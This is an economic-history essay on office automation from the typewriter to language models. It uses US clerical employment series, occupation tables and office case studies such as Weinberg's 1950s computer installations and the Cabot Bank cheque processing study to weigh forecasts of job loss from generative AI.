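# Office automation before generative AI, and what it implies for forecasts of job loss

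## Office machines before generative AI, and the argument drawn from them

Office automation is the use of machines for the writing, sorting, calculating and record-keeping that organisations once gave to clerks. It is much older than the computer. Punched-card machines and typewriters came into use in the 1880s, and employers have bought successive generations of equipment since, often in the hope of doing the same paperwork with fewer people. Since late 2022 they have also been able to buy software that reads and writes ordinary language, and warnings of mass job loss in offices have followed. People who believe the warnings and people who don't both cite what happened with the earlier machines.

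### Clerks, tasks and jobs

Clerical work means office and administrative support jobs, such as those of secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, record clerks, tellers and customer service representatives. The international classification of occupations, which the WHO reproduces, describes clerical support workers as people who "record, organise, store, compute and retrieve information". In the United States, these jobs belong to major group 43 of the official classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts postal workers and ambulance dispatchers in this group. Median pay for the group was $47,450 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Most of the jobs require no more than a high school diploma.

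The back office is the part of an organisation that processes records, payments and claims, largely out of customers' sight. It only partly overlaps with clerical work. A bank teller is a clerk who works at the counter, and an accountant may work in the back office without being a clerk. Journalists use "back office" loosely. The Star's *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a New York Times article of June 2026, groups customer service representatives, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and human resources specialists together and counts tens of millions of jobs. A figure for "the back office" therefore covers different people from a figure for major group 43.

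Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up tasks, jobs, occupations and workers. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". For a payroll clerk, computing a week's deductions is a task, and so is answering an employee who thinks the deductions are wrong. O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists twenty-one tasks, from posting hours and filing payroll tax returns to explaining benefits and running charity campaigns that involve payroll deductions. The Maldives Ministry of Finance, in its national version of the international standard, defines a job as the set of tasks that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. "Payroll clerk" is an occupation, with 161,100 employees in the United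 States in 2024. A worker is the person who holds a job, and can lose it while the occupation continues.

When a machine takes over some of a clerk's tasks, the employer may fill the freed hours with other duties or may combine two clerks' remaining duties into one job. Displacement, the loss of a task or job to a machine, is distinct from unemployment, which depends on whether the displaced clerk finds other work.

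### From the typewriter to the chatbot

Before office machines, clerks did their writing by hand. Early Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers* describes a New York merchant's clerk, around the 1840s, who spent his mornings duplicating the firm's letters until the mail left at half past eleven, and the rest of the day copying accounts and invoices. Typewriters, which spread from the late 1880s, replaced handwriting for fair copies. Someone still had to compose the letters, and typing became a job of its own. Adding machines and other calculating devices, which followed from about 1905, did the arithmetic, but people still had to key in the figures and decide which account they belonged to.

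Punched-card machines automated more of the work, because they could process the same record repeatedly without anyone copying it out. An operator at a keypunch recorded each transaction as holes in a card, a sorter put the cards in order, and a tabulator read the stack and printed totals. To list salaries by department and then by type of job, staff sorted the cards twice. Large companies adopted the method widely in the 1930s. People still punched the cards, wired the control boards and carried the stacks from one machine to the next.

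The mainframe computers of the 1950s used a stored program to run those separate steps together. General Electric, the first private company to buy a Univac, put its payroll on the machine in 1954, and many other companies did the same. Payroll followed the same procedure every week, covered thousands of employees and needed a great deal of arithmetic, and many firms already had the data on cards. The computer calculated wages and deductions, but people still had to prepare the data, and the volume of keypunching grew enormously. The BBC's *How the computer changed the office forever* quotes an operator who described her colleagues as nervous wrecks, working under a supervisor who could gauge each woman's output from the boxes of cards she filled.

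Those computers handled numbers, and text came later. Bair, in *PCs and the Office of the Future*, credits IBM with introducing word processing in the late 1960s. According to Haigh (2006), in *Remembering the Office of the Future*, it entered American offices in 1970 as an idea about reorganising typists, and only later came to mean editing text on a computer. By 1977 the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1977) was promising "a dramatic effect" on secretaries, their managers and every other white-collar worker. Word processors meant that typists no longer had to retype a whole page to correct it. Someone still had to draft the text and type the first version, though in the 1980s and 1990s personal computers shifted that typing from typists to the people who wrote the words. On the same computers, spreadsheets and accounting programs recalculated totals and posted entries to ledgers, while bookkeepers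 still classified odd items and traced discrepancies.

From the 1990s, company-wide databases let sales, stock and accounts departments work from one record, so clerks no longer keyed the same order three times. Websites and self-service machines then passed much of the remaining keying to customers. Sigelman's *How the internet rewired work* gives the example of clinics, where patient portals changed front-office work. Autor gives the example of airports, where check-in machines issue boarding passes and assign seats while staff rebook passengers who have missed their flights. Passengers now do part of the check-in work themselves, unpaid, so only some of it has been automated.

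Robotic process automation, common from the 2010s, is software that follows fixed rules to reproduce a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. It suited offices whose programs could not exchange data, where a clerk would read a figure in one window and type it into another. The software took over that copying but left clerks every case the rules did not cover, including invoices with an unfamiliar layout or written as a paragraph in an email.

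ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Systems that produce text, images or other content in this way are called generative AI. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that ChatGPT can converse in several languages and summarize long documents. It can also do clerical tasks such as reading correspondence, drafting replies and finding a fact in a document that has no set format. It is less clear which tasks will be left for clerks, but the obvious candidates are checking the output, ruling on disputed cases and answering for mistakes.

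### An argument in three steps

People argue from this history that machines took over routine office work long ago and the roles that remain survived the process, so forecasts of what the next machines will do need correcting.

Most people who make the argument think forecasts of job loss are too high. The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong*, from January 2026, sets out the reasoning. Computers took over routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer could write down as explicit rules. A job made up entirely of such tasks could vanish, as the typist's did. Most office jobs, though, also included tasks that did not follow rules, so computers made the people who held them more productive and freed time for analysis and judgment. On this view, AI will do much the same, because a system that handles 95 per cent of a task still needs someone for the 5 per cent that requires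 discretion or involves odd cases. *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist* disputes some of the employment figures in the piece, but the reasoning does not depend on those figures. The former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2026) repeated the argument under the heading "Why AI Won't Wipe Out White-Collar Jobs".

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, also criticizes forecasters for assuming that a job will disappear because AI can perform one of its tasks, without asking whether an employer can separate that task from the others or what people will do with the time saved. The criticism is fair, but it applies to optimists too, because knowing that a job contains several tasks is not enough to predict how many people an employer will want for the remaining ones.

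The first step of the argument holds only sometimes. Nela Richardson, the chief economist of the payroll company ADP, told Fortune (2026) that automating the routine layer of a job leaves work that calls for judgment, creativity and autonomy. But the tasks left after earlier technology took the rest included keypunching, and few office jobs have offered less autonomy. Autor and Thompson (2025) write in *Expertise* that removing tasks can raise or lower the expertise the remaining ones require, depending on the case. New routine work also keeps appearing, and some of what clerks do today is newer than the computer. Autor points out that employers usually give new tasks to people first, because people can improvise, and that machines become candidates only once someone has worked out a fixed procedure.

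### What "survived" can mean

The second step depends on a word with at least three meanings, and an office can pass one test while failing another.

The weakest test of an occupation's survival is whether its job title persists. Payroll clerks pass easily, since the summary in O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* (2004) is almost word for word the same as the current one. This shows only that some people still do work called by that name. Secretaries have kept their title too, though KLKN-TV's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* describes how word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling apps each changed what administrative assistants do. From here on, a "surviving occupation" means one that still employs people, whether many or few, after an earlier wave of automation.

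A stronger claim is that the number of clerks does not fall. Theory alone can't settle this, as the Early Office Museum explains for the typewriter and the adding machine. A machine reduces the need for clerks by cutting the labour in each letter or sum, but it also makes letters and sums cheaper, so firms order more of them and need more clerks to produce them. Either effect can be larger, and clerical employment in the United States has both risen and fallen over the past century or so.

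The third meaning is that the workers keep their place, which can be true when the other two are false, or the reverse. If a firm replaces bookkeepers who add long columns in their heads with lower-paid adding-machine operators, the number of clerks stays the same but the people change. A firm that shrinks by not replacing those who leave has fewer clerks but may not have dismissed anyone. In the 1950s many punched-card operators moved into the new data processing departments and so outlasted their machines. Workers who find another job have not necessarily kept their place. The National Academies could describe the industrialised world as "awash in jobs", and a displaced clerk may well find one, but Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution, worries in The Star's article that for many women in back offices it "might be a much worse job".

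### Two readings of the same survivors

One explanation for an occupation's survival is that its remaining tasks are hard to automate. Employers tried for decades to cut costs by replacing these workers and failed, which is evidence that the work needs something machines lack. If so, forecasts that estimate job losses by counting the tasks AI could do are too high.

On the second reading, the survivors were protected only by machines' inability to handle ordinary language. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) start from the concern that earlier forecasts "may understate the range of occupations exposed", now that large language models and other advances have eased the bottlenecks that once held computers back. The Star's article reports that many women whose secretarial jobs disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s went to college and moved into fields such as accounting and human resources, where jobs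 are now also at risk from AI. If this reading is right, a forecast that extends the slow pace of the past is too low.

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived a selection process. Looking only at the office jobs that remain leaves out the ones machines eliminated, so clerical work as a whole looks more resistant to machines than it was. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* offers this as a "gloomier explanation" of why jobs in South Korea seem hard to automate: Korean firms may already have automated the easy ones.

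The bias does not by itself favour the second reading, because the survivors may really be harder to automate. But the machines they survived followed explicit rules, so how reassuring their survival is depends on whether language models fail at the same things.

Some tasks also stayed with people for reasons that had little to do with how hard they were to automate. Autor notes that Nissan used far fewer robots to assemble cars in India than in Japan because Indian labour was cheap, so even a task that can be fully written down as rules may not be worth automating. In *The Robots Are Coming for Phil in Accounting*, the head of an automation firm recalls executives who, before the pandemic, turned down offers to automate their call centres or shrink their finance departments because they feared a backlash. Employers can automate such tasks as soon as prices or attitudes change, even if the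 technology does not improve.

A payroll clerk's morning may contain examples of both readings. A supervisor emails a disorganized explanation of why a driver's hours are four short. Reading the email was never a routine task, because nobody could write rules for every way a supervisor might phrase it. But it may well be codifiable work, a broader category covering any work whose output people can specify and check without much judgment. The output here is a number of hours, which the clerk can check against the schedule. When the driver then telephones with a different story, the clerk has to use judgment to decide whom to believe.

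## Counts of clerical workers over a century

Through most of the twentieth century, American employers bought office machines and hired more clerks. Clerical workers made up 5.2 per cent of employed people in the United States in 1910 and 17.4 per cent in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*. Their number rose from about 2.0 million to 22.6 million. Their share peaked at 19.3 per cent in the 1980 census and has mostly fallen since. The number of clerks still grew for another twenty years because the whole workforce was growing.

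The number of clerks grew until 1980, even as the use of tabulators, mainframes and the first word processors spread. After 1980, clerks' share of the workforce declined. Whether office machines appear to reduce clerical employment therefore depends on the years chosen.

### Five series and the breaks between them

Households report their members' work to the census, and coders sort the answers into a list of occupations. The Census Bureau rewrites that list every ten years, so a long series requires re-sorting the answers from different years into one list. The figures above use the 1950 list, which includes cashiers among clerical workers. The 1910 figures also include some unemployed people. Neither problem is big enough to explain why the clerical share more than tripled.

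Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reclassified workers in the 1950 to 1980 censuses using the 1970 list of occupations. By their count, clerical workers made up 12.0 per cent of employment in 1950, 14.8 per cent in 1960, 18.1 per cent in 1970 and 19.6 per cent, or 19.1 million people, in 1980. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describe the 1960s and 1970s as the time when American jobs moved from factories to offices. But the clerical share grew less than half as much in the 1970s as in the 1960s, so the slowdown began before most offices had a personal computer.

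The 1980 census used a new list of occupations, which moved 1.65 million cashiers from the clerical group to sales. The monthly household survey, a separate and much smaller source, switched to the new list in 1983. In that survey, clerical workers made up 18.5 per cent of employment in 1982 on the old list and 16.3 per cent in 1983 on the new one. Cashiers account for about 1.7 points of that 2.2-point difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by major occupation and sex, 1983 and 2002 annual averages* starts from the 1983 figure. Over the next two decades, clerical employment on the narrower definition grew by 11 per cent, while total employment grew by 35 per cent.

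Another list of occupations followed in the early 2000s. To connect it to the old one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics coded its survey records for 2000 to 2002 under both lists and used the overlap to re-estimate the figures back to 1983. The new office and administrative support group averaged 20.0 million people in the overlap years. Under the old list, about a quarter of them were outside the clerical group, including more than two million counted with executives and managers. A revision in 2020 moved people who restock shelves and fill orders out of the new group and in with transport workers.

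| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census, 1950 list | 1910: 5.2% (2.0 million) | 2000: 17.4% (22.6 million) |
| Census, 1970 list | 1950: 12.0% (6.9 million) | 1980: 19.6% (19.1 million) |
| Household survey, 1980s list | 1983: 16.3% (16.4 million) | 2002: 13.3% (18.2 million) |
| Household survey, lists since 2000 | 2000–02: 14.7% (20.0 million) | 2025: 10.1% (16.4 million) |
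| Employer survey | 2002: 22.8 million | 2023: 12.2% (18.5 million) |

Since about 2000 the number of clerks has fallen along with their share. The household survey found 15.8 million of them in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a little over four million fewer than in the overlap years. Employers' returns show a similar drop, from 22.8 million office jobs in the *2002 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* to 18.5 million in May 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023*, 2024).

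Some of that loss comes from the 2020 revision, which moved shelf stockers out of the office category. In the employer survey, office jobs fell from nearly 16 per cent of employment in May 2013, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office and administrative support occupations make up nearly 16 percent of U.S. employment* (2014), to 11.8 per cent in May 2024, according to a later bureau release. Because that drop includes the reclassified stockers, not all of it can be attributed to software.

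The two surveys also give different totals. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics tables, the household survey's clerical share for 2023 is 9.9 per cent, or about 15.9 million people, some 2.6 million below the employers' count of jobs. This is partly because households report each person's main job, while employers report every job on the payroll, including second jobs. The household figure rose to 16.4 million in 2025, but the government shutdown left that year without an October survey, and annual headcounts are too coarse to establish what has happened since 2022.

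Most clerical workers are women, so these swings have mattered much more to women than to men. Hunt and Hunt found about 27 per cent of employed women in clerical jobs in 1950 and over 35 per cent in 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose current definition is different, counted 15.1 per cent of employed women and 5.6 per cent of employed men in office and administrative support in 2025.

### The occupations underneath the total

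The total number of clerical workers can stay steady while individual clerical occupations grow or collapse. Hunt and Hunt followed 42 of these occupations through four censuses, and a few of them illustrate this.

| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 1,005,968 | 1,539,017 | 2,875,826 | 4,058,182 |
| Bookkeepers | 744,053 | 973,224 | 1,633,490 | 1,804,374 |
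| Typists | 60,534 | 547,923 | 1,041,804 | 799,561 |
| Stenographers | 429,424 | 283,486 | 136,197 | 91,593 |
| Keypunch operators | 75,091 | 169,000 | 290,119 | 382,118 |
| Tabulating-machine operators | 9,725 | 26,937 | 8,685 | 3,345 |
| Computer operators | 868 | 2,023 | 124,684 | 391,909 |

The number of tabulating-machine operators nearly tripled in the 1950s, then fell by almost nine-tenths over the next twenty years as computers took over the processing of punched cards. By 1980 there were more than fourteen times as many computer operators as there were tabulating-machine operators in 1960. The number of keypunch operators also grew. A forecaster in 1960 who assumed that tabulating jobs were secure because they were growing rapidly would have been wrong within a few years.

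The number of stenographers, who took down speech in shorthand, fell by 79 per cent. Hunt and Hunt regard this as a rare case of a machine clearly replacing a human skill, because dictating machines could do the stenographer's work. There were 2.3 secretaries for every stenographer in 1950 and 44 in 1980. Teachers' aides were among the fastest-growing occupations classed as clerical, rising from 6,105 to 207,391, but their growth had little to do with office machines.

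The typists' figures are harder to trust. The 1950 count of only 60,534 for the whole country is hard to believe, because offices had been full of typewriters for half a century. Hunt and Hunt had to convert the 1950 answers twice, first to the 1960 list of occupations and then to the 1970 one, and some typists may well have ended up in other categories. The household survey shows the number of typists level at a little over a million from 1972 to 1980, with a clear drop only in 1982. This casts doubt on the 23 per cent fall in the 1970s, which looks like an effect of the word processor.

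The census series based on the 1950 list of occupations continues past 1980, and it shows clerical occupations starting to decline at different times. Telephone operators' share of employment began to fall after 1950, that of secretaries, typists and bookkeepers after 1970, that of bank tellers after 1980 and that of cashiers after 1990. Receptionists, bill collectors, vehicle dispatchers and attendants in doctors' and dentists' offices were still gaining share in 2000. Workers in these growing occupations spend much of the day talking to people, so the pattern fits both explanations of why some clerical occupations survived.

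### Where four million new clerical jobs came from

Between 1972 and 1982 the number of clerical workers rose from 14.3 million to 18.4 million, and Hunt and Hunt divided the increase into three parts. The number of clerks in an industry equals its total employment multiplied by its staffing ratio, the share of its workers who are clerks. Clerical jobs can therefore grow because the whole economy grows, because industries that use many clerks grow faster than the rest, or because staffing ratios rise. Only changes in staffing ratios are direct evidence about the effect of office machines.

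Finance, the heaviest user of office automation at the time, illustrates the calculation. It had 2,007,000 clerical workers in 1972. Total employment in the economy grew by 21.1 per cent over the decade, and at that rate finance would have added 424,000 clerks. Because finance grew faster than the economy, it would have added another 457,000 if its staffing ratios had not changed, bringing the total to 2,888,000 in 1982. The actual total was 2,750,000, which was 138,000 lower because the ratio of clerks fell.

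Clerical employment across all industries rose by 4.1 million. General growth contributed about 3.0 million, changes in industry mix 625,000 and changes in staffing ratios 466,000. So after two decades of mainframes, employers were using slightly more clerks per hundred workers than before. Staffing ratios had already fallen in a few sectors besides finance, and the declines subtracted 97,000 clerical jobs in utilities, 71,000 in wholesale trade and 153,000 in public administration.

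In this calculation, a staffing ratio can also rise because other workers lose their jobs. The ratios within an industry must add up to one, and 1982 was the bottom of a deep recession in which factories had laid off production workers, so the clerks who stayed made up a larger share of the workforce. Manufacturers of durable goods gained 119,000 clerical jobs from changes in staffing ratios, which these layoffs may or may not explain. Cashiers also complicate the total, because hardly any of them worked in an office. The household survey found nearly 700,000 more cashiers in 1982 than in 1972, about one in six of all the new clerical jobs.

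The finance figure is the most suggestive here because it shows headcounts rising alongside the use of machines, even as each unit of business needed relatively fewer clerks. The cause is uncertain even in finance. Hunt and Hunt found that investment per employee in finance and insurance had grown about five times as much as the average since the late 1960s, yet measured productivity in those industries still lagged behind the rest of the private economy. Any labour the machines saved did not show up in the output statistics.

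### One occupation in sixty years

Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) examines what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census by 2010. Many had disappeared, but Bessen attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. The finding was widely repeated, for instance in the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60 years* (2017). Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 other occupations ended for lack of demand and five because their technology became obsolete.

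This is the weakest test of survival, because it requires only that a job title persist. Stenographers passed it in 1980 after losing four-fifths of their number, and tabulating-machine operators passed with only 3,345 left. The result also depends on how one classifies the causes of an occupation's disappearance. Bessen attributes the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence, because customers stopped sending telegrams and no machine took over the operators' tasks. The distinction is sound, but it would have made little difference to a telegraph operator looking for work in 1960.

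Bessen uses the count more narrowly, to show that nearly all automation so far has been partial. Complete automation of an occupation must eliminate its jobs, while partial automation can reduce or increase them. His statistical work on occupations since 1980 gives more evidence about employment. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7 per cent a year at the average level of use. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers more, and the net association was only 0.45 per cent a year. Typesetters, for example, lost work to graphic designers who had desktop publishing software. These are correlations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing. Still, they suggest that a clerk's job may depend less on her own use of computers than on her colleagues' use.

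### Losses that come in recessions

Clerks used to be fairly safe in a downturn. In the 1975 recession, clerical employment kept rising while total employment fell, as Hunt and Hunt show in the book-length version of their study. Between 1981 and 1982, clerical employment fell by about 100,000, its first genuine annual decline in a quarter of a century.

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu later argued in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that this had become the usual pattern for routine work. They found that since the mid-1980s almost all the loss of routine jobs had come in and around recessions, and that the jobs had not returned in the recoveries. If they are right, a few years without heavy job losses are poor evidence that the remaining jobs are safe, because employers may put off reorganising an office until a recession forces them to cut costs.

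The main objection is that their routine group combines office and sales jobs with factory and construction jobs. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015) that mid-skill workers have long been concentrated in volatile industries that lay them off in every recession, whatever the state of technology. The objection is stronger for machinists than for clerks, who had kept their jobs in 1975. But it means that the timing of job losses alone cannot identify the cause.

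### What else moves a headcount

Automation is only one reason the number of clerical workers changes. Bessen lists several others that people easily confuse with it: firms may send routine work abroad, buy it from a specialist supplier, move it from headquarters to branch offices or leave it to the customer. Each affects the figures differently. If an American insurer moves its claims processing to another country, the clerks drop out of the US count even though people still do the work by hand. Cheap communications may have made the move possible, but it would be wrong to count those jobs as automated when forecasting what machines can do.

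Outsourcing within the country doesn't change the national total of clerical workers, but it changes how they are distributed across firms and industries. If a manufacturer closes its payroll department and hires a payroll company, the manufacturer's clerical staffing ratio falls, the business services industry grows, and in Hunt and Hunt's decomposition the transfer appears partly as a change in industry mix. The effect could be large, because employment in miscellaneous business services grew more than sixfold between 1958 and 1984, and over a quarter of the industry's workers were clerical.

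Job titles change as well. The number of bookkeeping and billing machine operators fell by almost half in the 1970s, but Hunt and Hunt suspect that many of the same people kept doing the books on ordinary computers under another job title. Vague answers are a bigger problem. "Not specified" and "miscellaneous" clerical workers account for nearly a third of all clerical growth between 1970 and 1980. The "not specified" group shrank by almost half in the 1960s and more than doubled in the 1970s, which looks more like a change in coding than a change in office employment. After examining each occupation, Hunt and Hunt concluded that for most of them they could not tell from the totals whether technology had made a significant difference, "or in which direction".

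Hunt and Hunt's matched census figures show that the number of payroll clerks rose by 32 per cent between 1970 and 1980, from 165,815 to 218,387, and the number of secretaries by 41 per cent. The household survey also shows an increase in payroll clerks, from 185,000 in 1972 to 237,000 in 1980. Sigelman, however, writes that the number of payroll clerks "plunged 70% between 1970 and 1980" and that secretarial jobs fell by nearly 60 per cent, and he credits census data for both. A 70 per cent fall would have left about 50,000 payroll clerks in 1980. Comparing categories that do not match across the 1980 revision could produce a false collapse like this, but that explanation is only a guess. The number of payroll clerks did fall later, to 161,100 in 2024, about a quarter below the 1980 census count, though the definition had changed again.

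## Case studies of offices that automated

In the late 1950s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics visited offices that had bought computers, found out who had done the work before, and traced those people afterwards. This was necessary because a national count of payroll clerks cannot show what happened to the clerks whose own employer bought a computer. At the time, most companies that used computers for paperwork had owned them for only a year or two.

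### The first business computers

The bureau began with a careers guide, *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), which told young people what to expect from office jobs now that American organisations had installed about a thousand medium-sized and large computers. The machines displaced clerks who sorted and filed records or who ran adding, billing and bookkeeping machines. An insurance company with a computer still needed clerks to type and number policies, check that work, record medical examinations and change policyholders' addresses. Changing an address takes little judgment, but the request presumably came in a letter that somebody had to read. Paschell and Willis expected the least change for secretaries, receptionists, complaint clerks and bill collectors, who used their judgment or dealt with people.

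Weinberg (1960), in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, reported figures for 20 large private offices, seven of them in insurance, that had installed computers between 1954 and 1956. Each system cost more than $1 million to buy. The offices first used their computers for big repetitive jobs such as payrolls, premium notices and customers' bills. One manufacturer had needed five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees, and with the computer it prepared one for 4,000 in two days. All but one of the offices had been doing this work on punched-card equipment, so the computers replaced older machines as well as clerks. One insurer saved $215,000 a year by no longer renting 104 punched-card machines.

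Weinberg's team then used records from 18 of the offices to trace 2,808 employees of the units whose work had moved to the computer. The records ran from six months before the installation to a year after it. More than four-fifths of the employees had been posting, checking, filing, computing or running office machines. Only about 4 per cent had done correspondence, shorthand or secretarial work.

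| Situation one year after installation | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 53.3% |
| New position in the same unit | 552 | 19.7% |
| Moved to another unit | 279 | 9.9% |
| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 1.9% |
| Quit | 328 | 11.7% |
| Retired, died or took leave | 77 | 2.7% |
| Discharged | 13 | 0.5% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3% |

Employment in these units fell by about a quarter, though only nine of 2,808 people were laid off. Roughly 27 per cent of the original staff had moved to another unit or left the company, and managers replaced hardly any of them. The companies had prepared for this attrition. Automation took nearly three years on average from first study to normal running, which gave personnel departments time to stop hiring and leave vacancies open for the clerks they would have to move. Some offices worked overtime instead of recruiting. One hired married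 women on temporary terms to keep places free for permanent staff. An insurance company assigned women, and men likely to be drafted, to the units it meant to automate next, because it did not expect them to stay.

Many of the workers who left were young women who quit, presumably to marry. The offices therefore avoided layoffs partly because women left office work so often in the 1950s. Paschell and Willis report that some employers bought computers because turnover among clerks was so high.

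The clerks who stayed mostly did well. Close to a third had moved up a grade, though Weinberg points out that some of those promotions would have happened anyway. Just over 1 per cent had moved down, and their employers usually protected their pay. A tabulating-machine operator with 23 years' service at one insurer moved to a routine job several grades lower on the same salary. About one supervisor in twenty ended up doing routine clerical or machine work, which probably lowered their standing even when their pay did not fall.

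Few of the affected clerks got the new computer jobs. Of the 915 people programming, operating and managing computers in the 20 offices, only 52 came from the units that had lost work. Most of the rest came from other units in the same companies. A typical new programmer was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education and experience in accounting or in analysing office procedures.

Weinberg was careful not to generalize too far from these results. The companies were large and mostly in growing industries, and the study fell in a period of prosperity, so nobody could tell whether enough people would have quit in a recession to make layoffs unnecessary. According to one of his footnotes, a company whose business had contracted did dismiss some of the affected staff at the end of 1958, after the tracing had stopped. The affected units also held only about 5 per cent of the offices' employees,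 and most of the companies planned to give their computers more work.

Total office employment at 17 of the companies rose by 7 per cent between December 1953 and December 1957, while the number of clerical workers nationwide rose by about 15 per cent. Those figures suggest slower hiring, although companies that bought computers early may have differed from the rest in other ways. If computers did slow hiring, they hurt job applicants, who would not appear in a study that traces existing staff.

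Some of the saved labour went into new paperwork. Eight offices produced 18 kinds of report that had previously been too expensive to compile, including a weekly account of efficiency on each incentive-paid job. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), prepared for Congress, describes the same pattern a generation later, with organisations collecting more information and finding new uses for it as it becomes cheaper.

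### Complaints from the keyboard

Weinberg did not ask the clerks about their new duties. By the end of the 1970s, Working Women, a national association of office workers, was collecting clerks' complaints and campaigning on them. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* (1981), adapted from a Working Women report, objects more to how employers were changing the jobs than to how many there were.

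The operators' first grievance was the pace of work. Computer terminals let supervisors count what each operator produced, and some employers had begun to pay by the line of information processed. Donald Vadnais of the manufacturer 3M welcomed the change: "Business can finally monitor and measure the clerical function." Supervisors had already measured keypunch output in the 1950s, but terminals extended this to clerks whose work had been harder to count. Operators also reported eyestrain, headaches and back pain from sitting at the screens.

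Studies that Working Women cites found that word-processing equipment raised typing speed by 50 to 150 per cent. But in 1979, clerks who worked at terminals earned an average of only $7 a week more than conventional typists, and in many southern and western cities they earned less.

The complaint about deskilling, meaning the removal of skill and discretion from a job, is harder to assess. Working Women cites a federal study from the 1960s in which 70 per cent of the new automated jobs at a large bank had low ratings, and a bank that cut the average pay of certain clerks by 22 per cent after automating. Each example comes from a single bank, and a campaigning organisation had good reason to choose the worst cases. Working Women also cites a 1977 study of five large employers by the sociologists Evelyn Glenn and Roslyn Feldberg, who found that the proportion of low-level clerical jobs stayed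 the same after computerisation. This finding falls short of the complaint because it shows no growth in poor jobs. But Glenn and Feldberg also found that the automated jobs were narrower and more mechanical, and that employers rarely promoted clerks into the new skilled posts, a pattern that Weinberg's 52 transfers fit well.

Working Women conceded that banks and insurers were still hiring. The Department of Labor had found in the 1960s that banks could handle the same volume of work with 40 to 50 per cent less labour. But between 1960 and 1973 bank transactions grew by 8.3 per cent a year, and bank employment grew by 4.5 per cent. From 1973 to 1976 the two rates were 7.2 and 3.2 per cent. Most of the slowdown in employment growth came from slower growth in transactions. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, so banks were saving labour at about the same speed in both periods, although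 the article presents the second as a sign that automation was starting to affect bank employment.

Insurance attracted researchers because insurers employed so many clerks and had been among the first to buy computers. The National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987) includes the industry among its case studies of women workers and information technology. *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work* compares four insurance cases and finds companies using similar technology in opposite ways. Some split the work into small standard tasks under close control, following the principles Frederick Taylor developed for factories. Others combined tasks and let workers make more of the decisions, and some mixed the two approaches. If that is right, Working Women was describing a choice managers had made, and others with the same equipment could choose differently.

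### Cheques on two floors of a bank

The best evidence for that comes from a single American bank in the 1990s, where two departments received the same technology and reorganised in different ways. The bank was one of the country's 20 largest, and Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) give it the pseudonym Cabot Bank in *Upstairs, Downstairs*. Over 15 months from April 1998, they interviewed managers and clerks, watched both departments at work and obtained the bank's records of pay and productivity.

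Deposit processing was downstairs. A shop would send in several hundred cheques with a deposit slip, and a proof machine operator handled the whole package. She took out the staples, turned the cheques to face the same way, keyed in each amount and checked the total against the slip. If the figures disagreed, she looked for the cause, which might be her own mistake, the shop's mistake or a cheque lost on the way. A machine then sorted the cheques by account number, which banks had been printing in magnetic ink since the 1950s. Customers wrote the amounts themselves, so a person still had to read them.

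In 1994 the bank began photographing cheques as they passed through the sorter and installed software that read the amounts from the pictures. Clerks no longer had to carry paper from desk to desk, so the proof machine operator's job became easier to divide. The bank followed a standard plan from its equipment supplier.

| Task | Who did it in 1988 | Who did it in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove staples, turn cheques | Proof machine operator, $10.03 an hour | Cheque preparer, $9.51 |
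| Key clearly written amounts | Proof machine operator | Computer |
| Decipher and key unclear amounts | Proof machine operator | Keyer, $10 plus bonus |
| Find errors in the deposit | Proof machine operator | Image balancer, $11.00 |
| Staff per million cheques | 67 | 53 |

All wages are in 1998 dollars. The best keyers made $13.50 an hour with bonuses, which the bank could calculate easily because the computer timed their work. Most of the former operators became image balancers after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. The department therefore had both the narrow, timed keying that Working Women had complained about and a slightly better-paid job in which clerks still had to work out what had gone wrong.

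By 1999 the software could read the amounts on about 57 per cent of the cheques. Handwriting was the main obstacle, but the bank also chose how much to leave to clerks. Correcting a misread amount after it reached a customer was expensive, so the bank adjusted the software to keep the total cost of processing down, even though this meant passing clerks some cheques that it had read correctly. Employers who use language models face the same decision, so the share of cases that clerks still handle depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on the machine's ability.

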